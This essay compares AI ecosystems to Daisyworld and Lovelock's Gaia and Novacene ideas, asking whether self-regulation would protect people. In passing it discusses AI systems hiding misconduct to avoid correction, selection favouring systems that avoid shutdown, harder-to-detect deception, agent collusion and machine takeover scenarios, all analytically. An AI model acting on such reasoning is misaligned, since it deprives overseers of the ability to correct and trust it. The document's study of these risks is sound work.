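Daisies both change the temperature and depend on it. They also change the planet's albedo, but they do not need it to have any particular value, and it rises as the star brightens. For AI systems, public tolerance might work like temperature. If they caused enough harm, people would use them less and governments would restrict them, which would slow the spread of harmful and harmless systems alike. But much that people care about may be more like albedo. For example, AI systems could reduce citizens' influence over their governments and spread just as well afterwards, in which case no feedback would protect that influence.

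In Daisyworld, local and global effects agree, since a white daisy cools both its own patch and the planet. An AI agent that is hard to hijack may be similar, because it protects both its owner and everyone its owner deals with. By contrast, an agent that wins customers by flooding the internet with junk benefits its owner while everyone shares the harm. Arthur and Nicholson's simulated planets regulated themselves without this agreement, but only through sudden upheavals, and people would have to live through any equivalent upheavals among AI systems.

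Evolving temperature preferences undermine the daisies' regulation. Weber and Robinson, in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, concluded that adapting daisies "are no longer homeostatic". Lenton and Lovelock found that evolving colours can extend regulation. A new colour changes the climate, whereas a new preference only makes the existing climate easier to bear. Developers can adapt AI systems in both ways. If customers abandon agents that deceive them, developers may respond with honest agents or with agents whose deception is harder to detect, in which case customers stop leaving even though they are still being deceived.

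The wiki asks about parts that can model the whole, and such parts could either help or hinder regulation. Daisies respond to a temperature change only after it has happened, which Conant and Ashby considered an inferior kind of regulation. They contrasted it with a cow in a cold wind, whose skin senses the cold so that its body can make more heat before its blood cools. AI systems that foresaw a crisis could act early too. But they could also foresee being corrected, and an agent that expects people to shut it down for misconduct has a reason to hide the misconduct.

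Daisyworld's regulation depends on outside change being slow. Watson and Lovelock let the daisies settle at each luminosity before raising it. By the growth equations, near L = 1, daisies remove almost two-thirds of a small temperature error in about four units of time, and the average daisy lives for 3.3. The planet therefore corrects its temperature at roughly the pace at which daisies replace one another, and it could not keep up with much faster change. New AI systems can replace old ones within months, but courts and legislatures often take years to respond to them. A more basic difference is that daisies have no effect on their star, whereas AI systems that help to build more capable successors are like daisies that make the star brighter by growing.

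Even so, AI systems might well keep some quantities steady, such as the price of computing power. The second premise is plausible for particular variables but doubtful as a general claim.

### Regulation for whose benefit?

Even if the second premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. Arthur describes Daisyworld as settling at temperatures "close to the optimum for both species", and both species are daisies. The first premise is about inhabitants in the sense of the parts whose growth regulates the system, and these may not include the people the conclusion is about.

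Daisyworld could also have a moss that survives only between 0 and 15 °C and is too sparse to affect the planet's albedo. At L = 0.8, the planet without daisies is at 10.6 °C, which suits the moss. Daisies warm the planet to 24.7 °C, which would kill the moss even though the regulation is working very well by the usual measures.

Regulation also makes the situation harder to correct. Suppose somebody tries to cool the planet for the moss by dimming the star from L = 1.2 to L = 1.0. A bare planet would cool by 14 degrees, but the planet with daisies warms by almost 2 because black daisies replace white ones. Homeostasis opposes disturbances whatever their purpose, so a self-regulating population of AI systems could resist well-meant reforms as effectively as accidents. Its stability would be reassuring only if the stable state were a good one. Edo Segal comes close to conceding this in the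 foreword to *James Lovelock — On AI*, which includes the question of whether humans will be "part of the next equilibrium or part of the fossil record".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason in 2023 to expect a bad outcome. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions. In his account, companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that hold back, and the systems that spread most will be those good at gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, even if nobody wanted those traits. Hendrycks called such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, which does not depend on their motives.

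Hendrycks's fear that selection will not favour people is compatible with Daisyworld. In both cases selection acts on individuals, whatever the effect on the whole, and in Daisyworld the result happens to suit the individuals that selection favours. Hendrycks may, however, overestimate how freely AI systems will compete.

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen through many decisions that each seemed sensible, without any AI seizing control.

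In Daisyworld's terms, people are still daisies. They affect the economy and its growth depends on them, so economic conditions that harm most people tend to weaken the economy itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe people changing from daisies to moss. In the discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one commenter expects the same change in the labour market, where AI systems could take every job unless people worked for less than it costs to stay alive. The commenter concludes that humans will survive only through benevolence. That conclusion seems too quick, since people may also own property and hold political power, though competition alone guarantees neither.

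### Breeding AI systems

The optimists' best reply is that people decide which AI systems to build, buy and switch off, so the systems do not spread by themselves. *The Selfish Machine*, a response to Hendrycks, compares this to domestication, in which breeders with foresight choose which animals reproduce. People can select AI systems for traits such as docility and obedience, so even fierce market competition need not favour selfish ones.

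If that is right, human approval is part of what sets each AI system's growth rate, and people are not in the position of the moss. A system that made life worse for its users would lose them, much as black daisies lose ground on a hot planet. No one would have to design the whole population of systems, because users would steer it through millions of separate choices. This is a much better argument than the bare analogy with Daisyworld, but it is a different one, since it depends on people continually selecting the systems.

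This argument has the same weaknesses as breeding. Breeders can select only for what they can observe, and an AI system that only seems obedient may be hard to tell from one that is. Breeders also choose animals for their own purposes. Armies and advertisers will likewise choose AI systems that serve their own interests, and the people those systems are used on have little say in the choice. *The Selfish Machine* itself accepts that AI systems that went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing freely, could be a grave danger.

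The reply and the argument from gradual disempowerment therefore differ mainly on how long human choices will continue to determine which AI systems spread. When a company lets one AI agent choose which other AI services to hire, its customers' preferences affect the choice only as far as the agent considers them. Researchers could partly settle this question by tracking how many such choices people still make themselves, and how often they can tell a good system from one that merely looks good.

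## Gaia and the idea of a planet-wide intelligence

If people one day stop choosing which AI systems spread, something else would have to protect them, and Lovelock thought Gaia would. He argued this in *Novacene* (2019), which he wrote with the journalist Bryan Appleyard.

### Lovelock's argument in "Novacene"

The Novacene is Lovelock's name for an age, already beginning, in which people are no longer the cleverest beings on Earth. He called their successors cyborgs, by which he meant wholly artificial beings that would design and build themselves, starting from today's AI systems. He expected them to think about 10,000 times faster than people, roughly the gap he saw between people and plants. The word "cyborg" now usually means a mixture of flesh and machine. Manfred Clynes, who later introduced rein control, coined it with Nathan Kline in 1960.

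By Lovelock's figures, the Sun has brightened by 20% in 3.5 billion years, which would have heated Earth's surface to 50 °C if living things had not kept it cool. As the Sun continues to brighten, neither cyborgs nor people could survive if the planet overheated. He argues that cyborgs would see that organic life already cools the planet, and so would preserve it, including people. In an extract from the book, Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), Lovelock concluded that "Gaia will keep the peace" between humans and machines because each will need the other.

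Lovelock uses Daisyworld in the book as evidence that life can cool the planet. Meehan Crist's review in the London Review of Books, *our cyborg progeny* (2021), quotes the passage, in which Lovelock describes the two colours of daisy and invites the reader to "scale up this model" to all the plants and animals on Earth. Even if the model scales up, it supports only the claim about cooling. The peace depends on cyborgs foreseeing what would happen without organic life and acting to prevent it, and daisies have no foresight. Regulation can even continue after one colour has died out, which happens to the black daisies under a bright star and to the white ones in the variant with clouds.

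### Would machines need the living world?

Life may not be what keeps Earth cool, since a simulated Earth without life also stayed mild. Crist reports that Watson later stopped treating climate regulation as something any living planet will have. Watson suggested instead that complex life could never have evolved on Earth without a steady climate. If so, people were bound to find a steady climate in Earth's past, and cyborgs could infer little from it about how far they could rely on life in future.

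Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* (2020), defends the claim that cyborgs need a cool planet by supposing that AI beings will be about as vulnerable to heat as people. That seems wrong, because computer processors routinely run hotter than 60 °C. Lovelock's concern about runaway heating supports the claim better. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, a post for Earth Day, cites his warning that at 47 °C the planet would start heating irreversibly towards the condition of Venus, which few machines would survive.

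The Sun's warming would give cyborgs little urgent reason to look after forests. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock* (2019), Lovelock said the Sun would become too hot for life in several hundred million years, which would be like several trillion years to beings that think 10,000 times faster than people. Greenhouse gases are a more urgent threat, but people emit them, so a cyborg that wanted a cool planet might prefer to restrain people.

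Machines can also stay cool without cooling the planet, for instance if a company moves them to the ocean floor. In *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* (The Ecologist, 2025), the ecology writer Herbert Girardet questioned Lovelock's optimism, asking "how can he be so sure?" He noted that cooling can take about 40% of a data centre's energy, and that developers were considering sites in cold regions, on the ocean floor and in space.

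Organic life is not the only way to cool a planet. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that cyborgs might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* (2019), a sympathetic review, predicts that they will use geoengineering as well as conserve life. By Lovelock's figures for the Sun, mirrors that blocked 1% of sunlight would offset about 200 million years of brightening. In a review for UnHerd, Tom Chivers, who has written a book on AI risk, pointed out that machines as powerful as Lovelock's cyborgs might remove the atmosphere altogether or turn the whole Earth into processors.

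Lovelock anticipates some of this in the book. According to the Earth Day post, he asked why cyborgs should stay on Earth, and whether electronic light collectors might replace plants, leaving less oxygen in the air. The planet might then regulate itself for the benefit of something other than the present biosphere. Chivers quotes Lovelock's expectation that in the end "organic Gaia will probably die".

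Even if cyborgs needed organic life, they might not need people. Crist finds it unclear what humans would add to controlling the climate, and wonders whether cyborgs would keep them out of nostalgia. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that people contribute intelligence, whereas plants capture the energy of sunlight. But cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence of their own. Appleyard defends the book, but writes of Gaia that "she doesn't need us". Lovelock sometimes called people the cyborgs' future collaborators, and sometimes compared people to pets or to the plants that Londoners go to see at Kew Gardens.

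A more modest claim still holds, which is that new machines would have a real reason for restraint while they depended on people and the organic world. Lovelock's wording allows for this. He wrote that cyborgs would need the organic world "initially at least", and hoped that people could enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. The machines would depend on power stations, mines and factories that people run, and on a climate that nobody fully understands, so destroying any of these before they had replacements would be reckless. But the reason for restraint would end when the dependence did, which is also the worry about gradual disempowerment.

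Lovelock could accept that outcome more easily than his critics because he cared most that the cosmos should continue to know itself. He thought it had come to do so through people, and that cyborgs would carry on the task. Chivers doubts that they would, since very capable machines might have no consciousness. His main complaint is that Lovelock treats the future as inevitable, when it depends on what people build. Lovelock did make an exception for weapons. Girardet quotes his view that letting adaptive computer systems evolve on military platforms could be the "deadliest idea yet" for replacing organic life. If the design of weapons matters that much, people cannot rely on Gaia to keep the peace.

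### From biosphere to technosphere

Lovelock's cyborgs would regulate the planet on purpose, as one group of its inhabitants. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, consider whether intelligence could belong to the planet as a whole. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that a planet acquires and applies on a global scale, and that is part of how its air, oceans, life and technology work together. They distinguish four stages and use "technosphere" to mean the combined activity of a planet's technology.

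| Stage | On Earth | Effect on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Until about 2.5 billion years ago | Life has only weak effects on the planet as a whole |
| Mature biosphere | From then until the industrial age | Life strongly shapes the air, sea and land, and may help to stabilise them |
| Immature technosphere | Today | Technology pushes the planet into new states that nobody intended |
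| Mature technosphere | Not yet reached | A civilisation deliberately adjusts its effects to keep itself and the biosphere going |

Frank and colleagues propose five properties that a planet with such intelligence would have. Its intelligence would be emergent, belonging to the whole planet rather than to any part. Information would flow through networks that link living and non-living systems. Some of that information would be semantic, meaning that it matters to whatever receives it. For example, a sugar gradient in water becomes meaningful when a bacterium senses it and swims towards the sugar. The planet would be a complex adaptive system, in which many semi-independent parts create large patterns that in turn influence the parts. Finally, it would be autopoietic, or self-producing, like a cell making the molecules that keep it alive.

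On this scheme, Earth today has less planetary intelligence than it had before industry. Its communications and governments carry plenty of meaningful information, but industry is damaging the conditions that industry itself needs, so the planet has become worse at maintaining itself. Frank and colleagues describe the problem with a ratio from a climate model by Savitch and others:

γ = (s × p × N) / (b × ΔT)

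Here s is how strongly the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, p is the carbon dioxide each person produces, N is the largest population the planet can support, b is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above 1, the civilisation changes the climate faster than natural processes such as rock weathering can respond. A mature technosphere would keep γ below 1. In one run of the model, which starts from Earth as it was in 1850, a climate crisis begins around 2800 and halves the population within three centuries.

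The international agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator chemicals that destroy ozone, is the best example so far of a move toward planetary intelligence. Lovelock contributed in the early 1970s, when he used a detector he had invented to show that the chemicals had spread through the air as far as the Antarctic. Frank and colleagues call the response "nascent" planetary intelligence because separate governments still made the decisions. They doubt that a benevolent dictator would count, since control would then be local. They suggest that AI might help feed knowledge of global effects back into behaviour, but they don't assume it will, and they ask who a sustainable planet would be sustained for.

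Frank and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that the biosphere may have had some intelligence long before there were people. They point out that bacteria sense their surroundings, signal to one another, and show forms of memory and learning, so the microbes that shape the atmosphere may know something about the world instead of "just bumping into it". The evidence about bacteria is good, but it doesn't show that the biosphere as a whole knows anything, just as everyone in a crowd may know the way home without the crowd knowing anything. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they are deliberately stretching words like "knowledge", and they offer this early planetary intelligence as a conjecture.

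### Measuring what daisies share with their star

Frank later looked for meaningful information in a much simpler biosphere. In *Exo-Daisy World*, he, Damian Sowinski and Gourab Ghoshal made Daisyworld's star flicker at random by a few per cent, about as quickly as the daisies grow. They treated the areas under black and white daisies as an agent, A, and the planet's temperature and the star's brightness as its environment, E. They then calculated how much information the two share:

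I(A:E) = H(A) + H(E) − H(AE)

H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. If the daisies and their environment were unrelated, describing both together would take as many questions as describing each separately, and I would be zero. The more you can learn about one from the other, the larger I is. Most of this connection did not show up in simpler statistics. When the star's average brightness was fixed, plotting either colour's area against temperature or brightness gave a shapeless cloud of points.

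On most simulated planets, daisies either shared little information with their environment and covered little ground, or shared a lot and covered most of the habitable area. Cover rose sharply at about 2.5 bits of shared information and again at about 3.5, out of a possible 4.6. Above about 3.5 bits, extra information made no difference. The gap between the two rises may be a form of hysteresis, with daisies needing more information to get established than to survive. The exact numbers depend on how finely the team divided the data.

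These results show that information and survival are correlated, but not that the daisies survive because of the information. In the theory behind the study, researchers test for causation by scrambling the information and checking whether the agent does worse. The team skipped this step because it would have taken too much computing, so they did not claim to have found a strict threshold for meaningful information. They also called Daisyworld "fundamentally a toy model" and did not claim to have discovered any new behaviour in it.

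Daisyworld would probably pass the scrambling test. If daisies grew at rates set by random temperatures, the mix of colours would no longer change with the star's brightness, and the daisies would stop regulating the planet's temperature. But a house with a thermostat would pass a similar test, since its temperature would drift if the thermostat received random readings. Passing would therefore show that a system uses information, but not that it understands anything.

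### A network that somebody has to build

Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov borrowed the name Gaia for their proposed Gaia Network, which would contain knowledge in the ordinary sense. It would link many computer models, each of a particular part of the world, such as a farm. A software agent attached to each model would gather data, update the model, predict the effects of different actions, and then recommend an action or take it. They present the network as a more practical route to the goals of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan by the researcher known as Davidad to check AI systems inside a detailed simulation of the world before trusting them.

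Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype in 2023 and tried it with conservation projects in Colombia. Each agent handled one plot of land. It combined reports from the projects with satellite data, estimated the state of the land, and shared what it learned with agents for other plots. The prototype lacked two important parts of the design, the economic system for pricing knowledge and the models for judging which contributors to trust.

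The network shares more than a name with Gaia theory. Both draw on cybernetics and rely on many local feedback loops without a central controller. Selection plays a part too, because users would favour the models that predict best. Kaufmann and Leventov argue that the network would work because agents will correct their models as new observations come in, and bad models will lose influence without erasing good ones, much as open-source software improves although anyone can contribute. They do not use Daisyworld to support this argument, so neither its successes nor the objections to it affect their proposal.

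Kaufmann and Leventov's argument is about accuracy, and an accurate model can be used for harm as well as good. They recognise part of this danger. They accept that agents in the network could in theory collude against people and the biosphere, though they think good design could make this very unlikely. They also note that open competition would push developers to turn narrow agents into general ones, which would be harder to control.

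### Regulating and knowing

An agent in the Gaia Network may predict that a field will store more carbon next year, and measurements may prove it wrong. Nothing in Daisyworld can be wrong in this way, because nothing in it predicts what the star will do next. The mix of daisy colours matches the star's brightness, which is enough to make it a model under the good regulator theorem, but white daisies are still abundant just before the star brightens enough to kill them all.

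*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system of collective prediction, credits the Gaia tradition with explaining how natural processes can stabilise a planet. But it also calls for a system, which people would have to build, that models Earth and its societies, anticipates possible futures and uses the results to guide collective action.

A planet might conceivably come to know things without anyone building it to do so. Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022), in *Gaia as Solaris*, describe a "Gaia spectrum" that begins with living things depending on one another and their surroundings. It ends with a conscious planet that acts on its intentions, like the one in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, whose ocean keeps the planet's orbit stable. They think evolution could produce such a planet on some worlds, but only if all of its ecosystems became integrated into a single organism. Daisyworld,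 where two kinds of daisy compete for bare ground, is far less integrated than that.

Lovelock never claimed that Gaia was sentient, as Crist points out. In *Novacene*, he attributes understanding to people and later to cyborgs. He wanted Daisyworld to model regulation that needed no thought, so citing it as evidence that a planet thinks goes against its purpose.
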